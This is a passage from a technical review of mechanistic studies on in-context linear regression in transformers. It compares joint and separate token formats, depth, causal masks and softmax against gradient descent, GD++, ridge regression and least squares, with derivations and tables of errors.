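Their construction moves each label back to the position of its input, which a causal mask forbids. Under a mask, the input has to move forward to its label instead. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* builds a complete model along these lines in a 2023 proof about masked transformers on separate tokens. The first layer copies each input into the token of its label, a run of identical layers takes GD steps on the ridge loss, and a last layer reads out the prediction. The attention uses a ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero, in place of softmax. For a target error ε,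 the number of layers is about

3κ log(BₓB_w/(2ε)) + 2,

where Bₓ bounds the length of the inputs, B_w/2 bounds the length of the ridge weights, and κ is 1 + Bₓ²/λ for a ridge penalty λ on the average loss. The model can thus come as close to ridge regression as desired, and pairing costs one layer however high the accuracy. The GD steps cost far more. Even with κ as low as 2, each tenfold cut in the error takes about 14 more layers. That is an upper bound for one particular design, so trained models may need fewer.

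Pairing can also work without position codes. In Theorem 2 of Xing and colleagues, the first layer has a causal mask, and each token attends equally to itself and every token before it. The mask supplies information about order because later tokens average over more of the prompt. At the position of y₂, for example, the result contains a quarter each of x₁, x₂ and y₁, and five quarters of y₂. A second layer, which uses linear attention without a mask, multiplies the input mixture by the label mixture at every position and sums the products. Correct pairs such as y₂x₂ add up, while wrong pairs such as y₂x₁ have random signs and mostly cancel.

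However, they cancel slowly. The squared error, scaled so that always answering zero gives an error of 1, shrinks like d/log n. In five dimensions, ignoring constant factors, reducing it to 0.1 would take about 5 × 10²¹ examples. The theorem shows that two masked layers can learn from separate tokens in principle, but this mechanism alone can't explain accurate predictions from a few dozen examples.

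Position codes make the pairing much sharper. Xing and colleagues give each example's input and label tokens the same code, orthogonal to the codes of all other examples. If the tokens are wide enough to hold a code for every example, softmax in the first layer puts about half its weight on the input and half on its label. After a second, linear layer, the error is of order d/n, as it is for one GD step on joint tokens.

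### What a feed-forward network can recover

The sign-flip argument that one layer fails on separate tokens applies to attention without a feed-forward network. Akyürek and colleagues prove that a transformer layer with a feed-forward network can multiply numbers held in the same token, which offers a way around the argument.

Suppose the query attends equally to all tokens and stores the average input x̄ and the average label ȳ in spare entries. Without noise, ȳ equals w·x̄. The feed-forward network can then compute ȳ(x̄·x), which, like the correct answer, changes sign when w does. Dividing by the squared length of x̄ improves the prediction further. In the small example, x̄ is (1, 0.5) and ȳ is 1.5, so the prediction for the query (1, 1) after dividing is 1.8, close to the correct 2.

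In higher dimensions this recovers very little of w, because one pair of averages gives information about w in only one direction. For standard Gaussian data in 20 dimensions, the product with the best constant multiplier has an error of 19.1 and the version with division has an error of 19, compared with 20 for always predicting zero. Both figures are derived here, and more examples do not reduce either error.

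More heads could recover more of w. With position information, each head can take a different weighted average of the examples, and each average adds one equation for w. Twenty independent equations would determine all 20 weights, and a large enough feed-forward network could solve them. One layer on separate tokens could then match OLS, but only with the feed-forward network doing nearly all the computation.

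The induction heads task is a related problem that also requires linking adjacent tokens. A model has to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to solve this task. The task demands exact retrieval, so the bound doesn't carry over to approximate regression.

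The exception matters for the one-layer models in Akyürek and colleagues' depth sweep. These models received separate tokens but had feed-forward networks and several possible head counts, so the proofs for attention alone don't rule out their learning a useful predictor.

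## Experiments that change the token format

Small models can learn the regression from separate tokens if they have a second layer. They then behave roughly like joint-token models with one fewer layer, as expected if the separate format mainly adds the step of pairing each input with its output. There is less evidence about deep softmax models, the kind that match OLS, because none of the experiments below trains one on both formats.

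### Two layers and one gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model, with attention but no feed-forward networks, on alternating input and label tokens. Its loss fell only to the level of one gradient descent step. When each token held both an input and its label, their two-layer linear model did better than two plain gradient descent steps. The model with separate tokens therefore fell at least one step short of the model with joint tokens.

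They also measured how strongly the first layer's output at each position depended on each token in the prompt. Before the loss dropped to that of a gradient descent step, the output became sensitive to the next token but not to the others. The token after an input holds its label, so a step that pairs inputs with their labels would create this dependence.

The order of events doesn't prove that the second layer uses the copied labels. Blocking the copying in a trained model would test that directly. The comparison with gradient descent is also less thorough than it was for the single joint-token layer, because it covers only the loss, not individual predictions or weights. The match in loss is still what we would expect from the proofs.

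Learning to pair the tokens made training take about ten times longer, and training speed varied greatly with the random seed. Von Oswald and colleagues could not train the model with linear attention in both layers, so they used softmax in the first. Their Proposition 3 shows that a linear layer can pair the tokens in principle, so the failure came from training rather than from a limit on what the layer can compute.

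### Linear models trained on both formats

Dong and colleagues trained linear attention models on separate tokens and, for comparison, on joint tokens. The inputs had 4 dimensions, and each prompt contained 5 to 30 examples. The labels were also vectors, so the hidden task was a 4 × 4 matrix instead of a single weight vector. For each setting, they trained 40 models from different random seeds and reported the lowest error.

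The error of an L-layer model given separate tokens consistently fell between the errors of joint-token models with L and L − 1 layers. Having to pair the tokens therefore raised the error by less than removing a layer from the joint-token model did. Dong and colleagues explain that the first layer can transform the inputs while it pairs the tokens. They liken this to half a step of gradient descent.

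A short calculation from their update rule, done here, shows how much this half-step is worth in a two-layer model. Write S for XᵀX. The first layer can't form the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ from separate tokens, but it can mix each input x with Sx. When the second layer multiplies inputs by labels, the resulting weights have the form

αSw − βS²w,

where training sets the numbers α and β. Two plain GD steps of total sizes a and b give

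(a + b)Sw − abS²w,

which has the same form. Leaving aside a small term from the query's own input, the best two-layer model on separate tokens should predict as well as two tuned GD steps, although only one of its layers multiplies inputs by labels. With 20 standard Gaussian examples in 4 dimensions, and an error of 1 for always answering zero, one GD step leaves an error of 0.20 and two leave 0.055.

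The two-layer model of von Oswald and colleagues reached only one step of gradient descent, possibly because its first layer used softmax attention. An attention head that puts nearly all its weight on the next token can't also sum over all the inputs, as computing Sx requires.

Dong and colleagues also tried a third format, with an empty token between each input and its label to represent the arrow in a prompt such as "hot → cold". Errors were almost the same as with ordinary separate tokens, for both two-layer and three-layer models. So the label doesn't have to come directly after its input, as long as the model has position information.

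In the trained models, the first layer filled the empty tokens with weighted sums of the examples. Without noise, such a sum is also a valid example. If two inputs have labels 2 and 1, for instance, their sum has label 3. These extra examples contain no new information about the task, which explains why they didn't lower the error.

### Why linear attention could learn the pairing

Dong and colleagues used linear models with tightly constrained weights. The attention score between two tokens had only two parts: an inner product of their input entries, weighted by a learned matrix, and a learned number specific to their pair of positions. Labels could not affect the scores. The model could learn a separate number for each pair of positions because it received one-hot position codes afresh at every layer.

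In training, they further restricted every matrix except the table to a multiple of the identity, so the table was the only full matrix that a layer had to learn. A suitable number in the table's entry for positions 1 and 2 was then enough for the first layer to pair x₁ with y₁.

The task is harder for a general attention layer. In von Oswald and colleagues' design, the tokens include position codes, so the layer has to learn to compare positions, ignore the inputs and labels when computing scores, and move each label into the right entries. Linear attention adds every unwanted product directly to the output, while softmax can suppress such products by giving one token a much higher score than the rest.

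The starting weights may matter too. The second layer can learn to multiply inputs by labels only if the first layer has already paired some of them, but pairing them doesn't help until the second layer uses the pairs. Von Oswald and colleagues started from small attention weights, which make a linear first layer mix tokens very little. Dong and colleagues filled their position table with random Gaussian numbers, so their first layer mixed inputs with labels from the beginning.

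Given these differences, the constraints could plausibly explain why linear attention worked in one study and failed in the other. The best of 40 seeds could also be a rare success, and the two studies differed in dimension and regularisation, which might explain the results instead. Relaxing the constraints one at a time and counting how many seeds succeed would show which constraints matter.

The theory behind these models doesn't settle the question either. Theorem 1 of Dong and colleagues concerns critical points, the weight settings where the gradient of the training loss is zero. It shows that, under their constraints, such points, or points as close to critical as desired, exist among models whose position table links only tokens of the same example. Some of these models use one layer for pairing and the other L − 1 for GD++. But a model whose weights are all zero also meets the theorem's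 conditions, and it outputs zero for every query. The trained weights are better evidence. The learned position table closely matched the predicted structure, with a separate 2 × 2 block for each example.

### Copying in the other direction

None of the models so far had a causal mask. A mask reverses the direction of copying, so each label token has to copy its input from the token before it. In the worked example, the first pair arrives as (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2). Without a mask, the first token can become (2, 0, 2) by copying the label from the second. A mask prevents this, so only the second token can become (2, 0, 2).

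Later layers lose nothing from this change, since each pair is complete before the next input arrives. But an analysis of the first layer has to look for copying from earlier tokens. In the unmasked model, the sign of pairing is sensitivity to the next token, which a mask makes impossible.

Xing and colleagues varied the mask, the number of layers and the position information in separate-token models with softmax attention. They adapted Garg and colleagues' GPT-2 code, used 30 examples in 5 dimensions, and trained on the error for every label in the prompt. At test time they removed the label to be predicted and everything after it.

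| Layers | Causal mask | Position information | Result on test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | With or without | With or without | Fails |
| 2 | No | No | Fails |
| 2 | No | Yes | Fails, although the training loss is near zero |
| 2 | Yes | No | Learns, but a large error remains |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Learns best |

Without a mask, the two-layer model that lacked position information couldn't match labels to inputs, and the one that had it could copy labels during training, as a single unmasked layer can. Von Oswald and colleagues' two-layer model worked without a mask because they trained it to predict only the query's label, which never appears in the prompt. Xing and colleagues therefore needed the mask because of their training loss, and separate tokens don't require one in general.

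The failure of one layer suggests that the limitation proved earlier also applies to trained models, and possibly to models with feed-forward networks. Xing and colleagues don't list removing those networks among their changes to the GPT-2 code. If the networks were still there, the model didn't learn to use them to make up for the missing layer.

### How accurate the two-layer models became

In a longer run of 500,000 steps, Xing and colleagues measured the error of three versions of the masked two-layer model, which differed in their position information. The first had none. In the second, the two tokens of each example shared a fixed code, and training adjusted only its overall size. In the third, the codes were learned without constraints.

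With a mask, the test error has the same formula as the training loss, so it covers the predictions made after each number of examples from 0 to 30. The table compares the reported errors with benchmarks calculated for this report on the same 31 predictions. The gradient descent benchmarks use the best step sizes for each number of examples.

| Predictor | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always answering zero | 1 |
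| Two-layer transformer, no position information | 0.48 |
| One GD step | 0.37 |
| Two GD steps | 0.22 |
| Two-layer transformer, fixed codes | 0.20 |
| Two-layer transformer, learned codes | 0.19 |
| OLS | 0.10 |

OLS has an average error above zero because the first few predictions come before there are enough examples to determine the weights.

With position information, the two-layer transformer predicts much better than one GD step and slightly better than two. Von Oswald and colleagues also used two layers and separate tokens, but their model matched one GD step. Since format and depth were the same, something else must explain the difference. Softmax in the second layer and feed-forward networks are obvious candidates, but the mask, loss and data also differed. The average error can't identify the algorithm, but it shows that separate tokens don't limit a two-layer model to one GD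 step.

Without position information, the model does worse than one step of gradient descent. Xing and colleagues tested whether the equal averaging in their Theorem 2 is enough for learning without that information. They fixed the first layer's attention scores at zero and trained the rest of the model, and the error barely changed. The second layer can evidently learn from a crude mixture of inputs and labels, as long as the mixture differs between positions. This makes it more plausible that the random position table helped Dong and colleagues' linear models start learning.

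The attention maps fit this account. Without position information, the first layer spread its attention almost evenly, and the second often attended most to label positions. With position information, the first layer gave almost no weight to labels and high weight to inputs. In the paper's theory, a label token divides its attention equally between itself and its input. The trained layer put little weight on the label, but more was unnecessary because the layer adds its output to the token, which already contains the label. The maps show a single prompt, so they illustrate the mechanism but can't establish how consistently the model uses it.

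Pairing also takes up space in the tokens. When Xing and colleagues reduced the width of the token vectors from 64 to 12, the average error with 30 examples rose from 0.19 to 0.39. A vector with 12 entries can't hold 30 mutually orthogonal position codes, which makes it harder for the first layer to pick out the right input. Results at width 12 also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.19. A narrow model could therefore do badly on separate tokens even if it has enough layers.

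### Signs of copying in a 12-layer model

*How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* provides evidence of pairing in a model much closer to those that match OLS. The model has 12 layers, softmax attention, feed-forward networks and a causal mask, and it receives inputs and labels as separate tokens. The task differs slightly from ordinary linear regression because a fixed neural network first transforms each 20-dimensional input x into a vector Φ(x). The label is w·Φ(x) plus noise, where w changes between prompts. The best predictor is ridge regression on the transformed inputs, and the trained models come close to it.

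The transformation makes the copying easier to trace. Φ(x) isn't in the prompt, so the model has to compute it. If Φ(x) later appears in the label's token, attention must have moved either Φ(x) or x there.

The researchers looked for Φ(x) with linear probes, which are linear regressions trained to recover a quantity from the token vectors at a given layer. They could recover Φ(x) from the input tokens in layers 1 to 5, depending on how complicated the transformation was. It appeared later in the label tokens, around layers 5 and 6. In one of the clearest cases, the model computed Φ(x) by layer 5, copied it to the label tokens at layer 6, and began to approach the ridge prediction from layer 7.

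The copying looked imperfect, since the probes had larger errors at the label tokens. A probe also shows only that information is present, and later layers may not use it. Even so, the order of events is what one would expect if the model pairs its tokens before doing the regression. Pairing doesn't have to happen in the first layer, and here the model had to do other computation first.

A second experiment tested the upper layers more directly. The researchers froze layers 5 to 12 of a trained model and replaced the lower layers with a small front end. They then trained the front end on ordinary linear regression, without the transformation.

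The researchers tried three front ends. The simplest kept inputs and labels in separate tokens and applied the same linear map to each token. The second also applied one linear map to every token, but only after the researchers had copied each input into its label's token, so that one token held the whole pair. The third was a single transformer layer that took inputs and labels as separate tokens.

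With the transformer layer in front, the upper layers did nearly optimal regression. The front layer is very unlikely to have done the regression itself, because a one-layer transformer trained on its own had an error of about 1.01, no better than a trivial predictor. Here too, a feed-forward network did not enable a single layer to do regression on separate tokens.

The two linear front ends gave reasonable but clearly worse results. A linear map applied to each token can't move information between tokens, so the fixed upper layers must have done some pairing when the pairs weren't ready-made. Supplying the pairs helped only slightly, which suggests that pairing wasn't the main obstacle. The upper layers had learned to use vectors produced by the original lower layers, and a linear map may not reproduce those vectors well.

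### The comparison still missing

The experiment that supplied ready-made pairs to a deep softmax model comes close to changing only the token format. But it kept the separate input tokens alongside the paired ones, and the model's upper layers had already learned from separate tokens. The experiment therefore can't show what the model would have learned if trained on joint tokens from the start.

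None of the four studies trains a deep softmax model on both joint and separate tokens, with the same mask and loss, and compares both versions with gradient descent and OLS. Dong and colleagues make the closest matched comparison, but only for linear models of up to three layers with heavily restricted weights. If their result carried over, switching a 12-layer model from joint to separate tokens would increase its error no more than removing one layer would. Any increase would be slight, and far too small to turn a match with one GD step into a match with OLS.

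## Experiments that keep the format and change the depth

In both token formats, adding layers moves models towards least squares. The shallowest separate-token models are closest to a single gradient descent step, though not very close, and deeper ones match ordinary least squares. The shallowest joint-token models match one gradient descent step. Deeper ones outperform plain gradient descent, and by five layers their error is close to zero. Changing depth alone can therefore produce both the reported match to gradient descent and the reported match to least squares.

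### Separate tokens with one to sixteen layers

Akyürek and colleagues trained separate-token models with 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 layers on noiseless data in 8 and 16 dimensions. At each depth they searched for the best width and number of heads, so a shallow model could partly make up for having fewer layers. They compared each model with the candidate algorithms on prompts with fewer examples than dimensions, where many weight vectors fit the examples equally well.

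One-layer models came closest to a single GD step, models with two to four layers to ridge regression, and models with eight or more layers to OLS. The format, mask and loss stayed the same throughout.

The one-layer result is weak evidence for gradient descent, however. Akyürek and colleagues call the fit poor in absolute terms, and their comparison used GD steps so small that the predictions stay near zero. With 1 to 7 examples in 8 dimensions, the best total step size is between 0.0625 and 0.1, but by their formula the comparison used 0.02 and 0.04. A short calculation shows that a model answering zero to every query would differ from GD with the smaller step by about 0.02, after adjusting for dimension, and from OLS by 0.5. A one-layer model that had learned almost nothing would therefore also look much more like gradient descent than like OLS.

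The missing pairing step could explain the poor fit, since other one-layer models also failed on separate tokens. This is an inference, because Akyürek and colleagues didn't look for pairing in their shallow models. Giving the same one-layer model joint tokens would test it. If pairing is the obstacle, the fit to a GD step should improve sharply.

The ridge match at two to four layers doesn't show that the models were computing ridge. The labels had no noise, so OLS was the best predictor, and a model that resembled ridge was falling short of it. An unfinished run of gradient descent can also resemble ridge, because both shrink the weights that have less evidence behind them. In the two-dimensional example from earlier, three GD steps of total size 1/4 give weights closer to the ridge weights for a penalty of 0.5, (0.89, 0.67), than to the weights from one GD step or OLS. The candidates included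 no run of several GD steps, so the sweep's results fit either explanation.

Akyürek and colleagues also varied the width of the token vectors from 16 to 1,024, this time choosing the best depth and number of heads at each width. The models came close to ridge at a width of 16 for 8-dimensional problems and 32 for 16-dimensional ones. Since 16 was the smallest width they tried, the threshold in 8 dimensions may be lower. Their hand-built method for ridge stores a full matrix in a single token, which takes 64 entries in 8 dimensions and 256 in 16. The trained models evidently need less space per token. They may leave the information spread over the tokens of the examples, as gradient descent can.

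### Joint tokens and GD++

With joint tokens, K layers of linear attention can implement K steps of plain GD. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained models generally do better. A looped two-layer model, which applies the same layer twice, had a lower loss than two GD steps. An ordinary five-layer model, with different weights in each layer, had a lower loss than five. Both models matched GD++.

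In GD++, each layer takes a GD step on the labels and also changes every input, including the query:

x becomes x − γXᵀXx,

where γ is a number that training sets. This shrinks inputs most in the directions where they spread the most. If XᵀX has curvature s in some direction, the changed inputs have curvature

s(1 − γs)².

In the two-dimensional example, the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1) have curvatures 4 and 1. With γ = 0.1 they become (1.2, 0) and (0, 0.9), with curvatures 1.44 and 0.81, so the ratio falls from 4 to 1.8. The query (1, 1) becomes (0.6, 0.9). The least-squares prediction is still 2, because each fitted weight grows by the same factor by which its coordinate shrinks.

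The next GD step benefits because one step size now suits both directions better. On the original inputs, the best total step size is 0.4, which leaves each weight off by 60%. On the changed inputs, the best total step size is 0.89, and the error falls to 28%. A single layer gains nothing from the change because its GD step uses the original inputs, which is why the one-layer model matched plain GD and the deeper ones didn't.

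A γ as large as 0.25 would do harm, because the direction with curvature 4 would vanish from the inputs and later layers could never fit its weight. In the trained looped models, γ fell from 0.179 with 10 examples in the prompt to 0.029 with 100. That makes sense, because XᵀX is a sum over examples and grows with their number.

The changes also build on each other. Without noise, five plain GD steps can use powers of XᵀX up to the fifth. Counting powers in the formula above shows that five layers of GD++ can reach the 121st with only ten adjustable parameters. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* proves that GD++ can converge at a rate that normally requires a second-order method such as Newton's.

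The evidence that trained models use GD++ is strongest for the looped models. Their predictions matched those of GD++, and averaging their weights with hand-built GD++ weights left the loss unchanged. The five-layer model's predictions also matched almost perfectly once GD++ had its own step size and γ for each layer, but averaging the weights raised the loss. Von Oswald and colleagues suspect that their correction for scale caused this increase, since it is harder to get right when every layer has its own weights.

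They also trained a model with 12 layers, four heads and feed-forward networks, and it too behaved much like GD++. This model is about as deep as the separate-token models that match OLS, but it has linear attention and no layer normalisation.

### More layers when the noise varies

The joint-token data so far had no noise. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* tests a harder task, again using linear attention on joint tokens and no feed-forward networks. Each prompt has 20 examples in 10 dimensions and its own noise level, which the model must infer from the examples. The task extends one from *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023), whose experiments used only two noise levels.

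Ridge with one fixed penalty is no longer the best predictor, because the right penalty depends on the noise. The best prediction averages the ridge predictions for all possible noise levels, giving more weight to the levels that fit the examples better. The researchers didn't compute this average, but compared their models with three kinds of ridge regression: one with a constant noise estimate, one that estimates the noise from the errors of the OLS fit, and a version of the second with two more settings tuned to the task.

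Models with two layers behaved as if every prompt had the same medium noise level. With three or more layers, results improved across the whole range of noise levels. Four-layer models beat ridge with estimated noise when the noise range was wide, and models with five or more layers matched or beat tuned ridge. Models limited to GD++ came close to ridge with a constant noise estimate, but adding more layers didn't take them further.

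The unrestricted models could go further because linear attention can also multiply labels together. The sum of the squared labels grows with the noise, so a layer can use it to shrink the predictions more on noisy prompts. For long prompts of standard Gaussian inputs, the ridge estimate is roughly the OLS estimate multiplied by n/(n + σ²). With 20 examples, that factor is 0.83 when the noise variance σ² is 4 and 0.44 when it is 25. A second mechanism shrinks the GD step when a line fits the examples badly.

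In this experiment, a model with joint tokens learned to adapt its penalty to the prompt when it had more layers, so joint tokens do not limit a model to gradient descent with fixed settings.

### Two layers that learn to divide

Two papers from 2026 report least-squares solutions in even shallower models with joint tokens. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, trained models with two layers of linear attention, two heads and tokens of width 4 on one-variable regression with an intercept. Each prompt contained 50 examples, and the training target was the least-squares prediction for the query rather than its label.

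For a single variable, that prediction is

ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄),

where u is the query, x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and labels, V is the variance of the inputs, and C is their covariance with the labels. Linear attention can compute the averages in one layer and V and C in the next, but it can't divide. In Hagiwara's hand-built version, layer normalisation does that part. It divides a token by the standard deviation of its own entries. If two entries hold V and −V and the others are tiny, that standard deviation is nearly proportional to V, so normalising the token divides C by V.

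In one trained model, the main component of the output had a correlation of −0.994 with the least-squares prediction, and the final layer reverses the sign. But this model was chosen from ten runs because its normalisation seemed to do the division. The divisor in the second layer tracked V closely, with a correlation above 0.9, in only two runs. The run with the lowest error wasn't one of them, so such a small model must have other ways to reach the same predictions.

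In the follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, Hagiwara (2026) adds a mask that keeps the query out of the sums. The best model's squared distance from the least-squares prediction fell to 0.000058, and its overall output fitted the formula almost perfectly. The divisor again tracked V with a correlation above 0.9 in two of ten runs. Hagiwara also ran gradient descent on the slope alone, with the averages already removed. After four steps with a well-chosen learning rate, its error was 0.000061, about the same as the model's. We therefore can't tell from the output whether the model divides or iterates, although two layers leave little room for four steps.

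Regression with one variable is an easy case. Once the averages are subtracted, XᵀX is a single number, and inverting it takes one division. One gradient descent step of the right size gives the least-squares solution, so gradient descent and the closed form are nearly the same. With 50 examples, V varies little between prompts, so even a fixed step size works fairly well. With two or more variables, OLS needs a matrix inverse, and dividing by one number gives the right answer only if the curvature is the same in every direction.

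The unusual training target has little effect on which predictor is best. Hagiwara's noise variance was 0.04 and the slopes had variance 1, so with ordinary labels the best predictor would be ridge regression with a penalty of 0.04. With 50 examples, that penalty shrinks the least-squares slope by less than 0.1%. The least-squares target mainly removes label noise from the training target, which should make training easier.

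### Why both formats lead to the same predictor

Joint and separate tokens contain the same examples, so the best predictor, ridge or OLS, is the same in both formats as long as a separate-token model can match each label to its input.

This has a precise consequence for any model that comes close to the lowest possible loss. Let f be the model's prediction, m the best possible prediction and t the correct answer. Because m is the average of t given the prompt, the errors of m are uncorrelated with anything the model could compute from the prompt, and the average losses satisfy

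E(f − t)² = E(m − t)² + E(f − m)².

The model's excess loss therefore equals the average squared difference between its predictions and those of ridge or OLS. If extra layers reduce the loss towards its minimum, they must also bring the predictions closer to those of ridge or OLS. This holds in either format, whatever steps the layers take.

The five-layer joint-token model of von Oswald and colleagues had a loss close to zero on prompts with 10 noiseless examples in 10 dimensions, where OLS makes no error. Its predictions must therefore have been close to those of OLS, even though the paper describes the model as running GD++. Both descriptions can be right, because a model can take GD++ steps and still produce outputs close to those of OLS. Part of the disagreement between the original studies therefore comes from which algorithms each group compared its models with.

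The argument covers only prompts like those in training and doesn't establish how many layers a model needs. It also assumes that training uses the added capacity, which isn't guaranteed. A looped ten-layer model did worse than the ordinary five-layer one because its layers couldn't have different step sizes. Even when the average distance is small, differences on rare prompts can be large.

### What theory says about extra layers

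Two recent theories of depth, both using joint tokens, predict when more layers should help. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) analyses a simplified linear model whose layers update the labels but not the inputs, which rules out GD++. For standard Gaussian inputs and weights, the trained L-layer model performs L plain GD steps with the best shared step size, and its error approaches that of OLS as L grows.

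Their formula gives the errors below for noiseless labels, in the limit of many dimensions. An error of 1 corresponds to always answering zero. (The paper prints a different expression for one layer, apparently by mistake. Its general formula agrees with the one-step error derived earlier.)

| Layers | Half as many examples as dimensions | Equal numbers | Twice as many | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
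| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.0002 |
| 12 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.01 | below 0.0001 |
| OLS | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the format unchanged, adding depth brings the model closer to OLS in every column. Progress is slowest when the number of examples equals the number of dimensions, because some directions then have almost no curvature and plain gradient descent barely moves along them. Von Oswald and colleagues ran their experiments under those conditions, so GD++ had a lot of room to improve on plain gradient descent.

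Extra layers help little when prompts are very long. Bordelon and colleagues show that one layer is enough in the limit of infinitely many examples, provided that the inputs spread in the same way in every prompt. This agrees with the argument from the shared optimum, because one well-scaled GD step and OLS coincide in that limit.

The result changes if the spread of the inputs differs between prompts. Suppose the inputs have variance 4 in one direction and 1 in the other. If each prompt rotates these directions at random, a single layer can't store the right step size for each direction. By Bordelon and colleagues' formula, even with infinitely many examples, one layer's error is 11% of the error from always answering zero. This falls to 5% with two layers and 0.7% with four. A study that finds no benefit from depth may therefore have used prompts that were too long or too uniform to show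 one.

*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) compares deep and shallow models with the same communication budget, which is the total count of numbers that the layers can collect from the examples. For Gaussian weights, several layers do no better than one layer with the whole budget, which seems at first to contradict the depth sweeps. With a Gaussian prior, the remaining uncertainty about the weights depends on which quantities a model has measured but not on the results, so a model gains nothing by waiting for the first result before choosing what to measure next. This held in trained models, where a deep model, a one-layer model with feed-forward networks and a one-layer model without them all had about the same loss.

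This theory also assumes very long prompts of standard Gaussian inputs, where a single GD step leaves no error to correct. Akyürek and colleagues ran their sweep on short prompts, with fewer examples than dimensions, where the first step leaves large errors that later layers can reduce. The two results are therefore compatible.

Raj and Reddy's other case shows that the shared optimum depends on how the weights are distributed. They replace the Gaussian weights with tree-structured ones. With eight levels, the problem has 255 dimensions but only 256 possible weight vectors, each with eight nonzero entries. The sign of the first entry determines which of two others is nonzero, the sign of that one determines the next, and so on. A deep model can use each sign to locate the next nonzero entry, whereas a one-layer model must use combinations of entries fixed in advance. The deep models beat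 the one-layer models on this task, even with long prompts and an equal budget.

Ridge regression isn't the best predictor for tree-structured weights, so the added layers moved those models towards a different optimum. That optimum would still be the same for joint and separate tokens, because it depends on the examples and on how the experimenter draws the weights. The deep models of Garg and colleagues and of Akyürek and colleagues ended up near least squares because both groups drew their weights from a Gaussian.

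## Effects of the attention mask, softmax and the training loss

The attention mask, softmax and the training loss usually change along with the token format, so their effects could be mistaken for the format's. A causal mask makes deep models less accurate, but after training they still come close to ordinary least squares. With softmax, a single attention layer still performs roughly one gradient descent step. The loss and the number of examples mainly affect how easily a test can distinguish gradient descent from least squares.

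### How a causal mask can stop a model short of least squares

*CausalLM Is Not Optimal for In-Context Learning* (Ding, Levinboim and colleagues, 2023) analyses stacks of linear attention layers on joint tokens, with weights set by hand using von Oswald and colleagues' design for a GD step. When all examples can attend to each other, each layer turns the examples' labels into residuals and takes one GD step, and the predictions converge to OLS as layers are added.

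With a causal mask, example j can use only the residuals of examples 1 to j. The first example therefore fits itself without regard to the others, the second builds on that result, and so on. In the limit of many layers, each example has its own weight vector:

wⱼ = wⱼ₋₁ + (yⱼ − wⱼ₋₁·xⱼ) xⱼ/‖xⱼ‖².

This is online gradient descent, a single pass through the examples. Each correction fits the newest example exactly but can worsen the fit to earlier ones. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1), and the model receives the input (1, 0) with label 1, then (1, 1) with label 2. The first example gives the weights (1, 0), and the second changes them to (1.5, 0.5), which predict 1.5 for the first input instead of 1. OLS recovers (1, 1) from these examples, but this model does not, no matter how many layers it has.

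A short calculation gives the size of this effect. If the d-dimensional inputs are spread evenly around zero and the labels have no noise, each new example removes an average of 1/d of the remaining squared error, so a fraction (1 − 1/d)ⁿ is left after n examples. Ding and colleagues tested the hand-set model on 40 examples in 16 dimensions, where the formula gives an error of 0.40. The measured error stayed above 0.1, while the error with full attention kept falling with each layer.

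Without noise, the causal model eventually reaches the right answer as examples are added, although Ding and colleagues needed over 100 to get the error below 0.01. With noisy labels, it never does, because its corrections don't shrink as examples accumulate. The noise in each new label therefore keeps disturbing the weights. For standard Gaussian inputs and noise variance σ², the error beyond the label noise settles at σ²d/(d − 2), whereas for OLS it goes to zero.

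### Why causal models can still match OLS

Garg and colleagues' model has a causal mask, and its scaled error after 40 examples in 20 dimensions was 0.0006. The formula above gives 0.13 for the online algorithm, over 200 times as much, so the model can't be following that algorithm. The limit must therefore come from the hand-set weights rather than the mask itself.

Since the query comes last, the mask restricts only attention among the examples. This restriction matters in Ding and colleagues' design because the tokens have no spare entries, so the model has to store its progress in the examples' residuals. With wider tokens, the query could hold a weight vector w while the examples stayed unchanged. One head of linear attention could then score each example by w·xⱼ − yⱼ, multiply the score by xⱼ and add up the results, which gives the full gradient. Repeating this layer runs ordinary gradient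 descent under a causal mask.

The construction in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* performs ridge regression at every input position at once. Each position keeps its own weight vector and uses all earlier pairs again in every layer. The construction uses ReLU attention, so it proves that a causal mask is compatible with ridge regression, but not that trained softmax models work this way.

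Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, offer another way around the limit. The ridge prediction for a query x is

(Σ yᵢxᵢ)·(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x.

In this design, the layers gradually compute the second factor, (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x, separately for each position from the inputs before it. A single gradient descent step with this transformed query then gives the ridge prediction.

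They also trained causal models on sequences in which each state is a fixed linear function of the one before. Each state is the label for the previous state and the input for predicting the next. The model can therefore be given joint tokens and still be scored on a prediction at every position, because the current token doesn't contain the next label. One layer of linear attention matched a GD step almost exactly. Six layers behaved almost exactly like the multi-layer design and came close to least squares.

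These models combine joint tokens and linear attention with the mask and loss of the deep separate-token studies. One layer still matched a gradient descent step, and more layers moved the model towards least squares. Neither the mask nor the loss changed this basic pattern, although the inputs depend on each other, unlike in ordinary regression.

### What the mask costs trained models

Ding and colleagues also trained 24-layer softmax models on noiseless regression in 16 dimensions, with 40 examples per prompt. They appear to have used joint tokens here too, since an optional penalty pushes the output at each example towards zero, as in their residual design. The table gives their test errors for models with different weights in each layer. The last two columns are calculated for the same data, on which always predicting zero gives an error of 5.33.

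| Examples at test | Trained, full attention | Trained, causal mask | Causal limit of the hand-set weights | Best single GD step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.97 | 1.12 | 1.90 | 2.65 |
| 24 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.13 | 2.12 |
| 32 | 0.0095 | 0.040 | 0.68 | 1.76 |
| 40 | 0.0025 | 0.016 | 0.40 | 1.51 |

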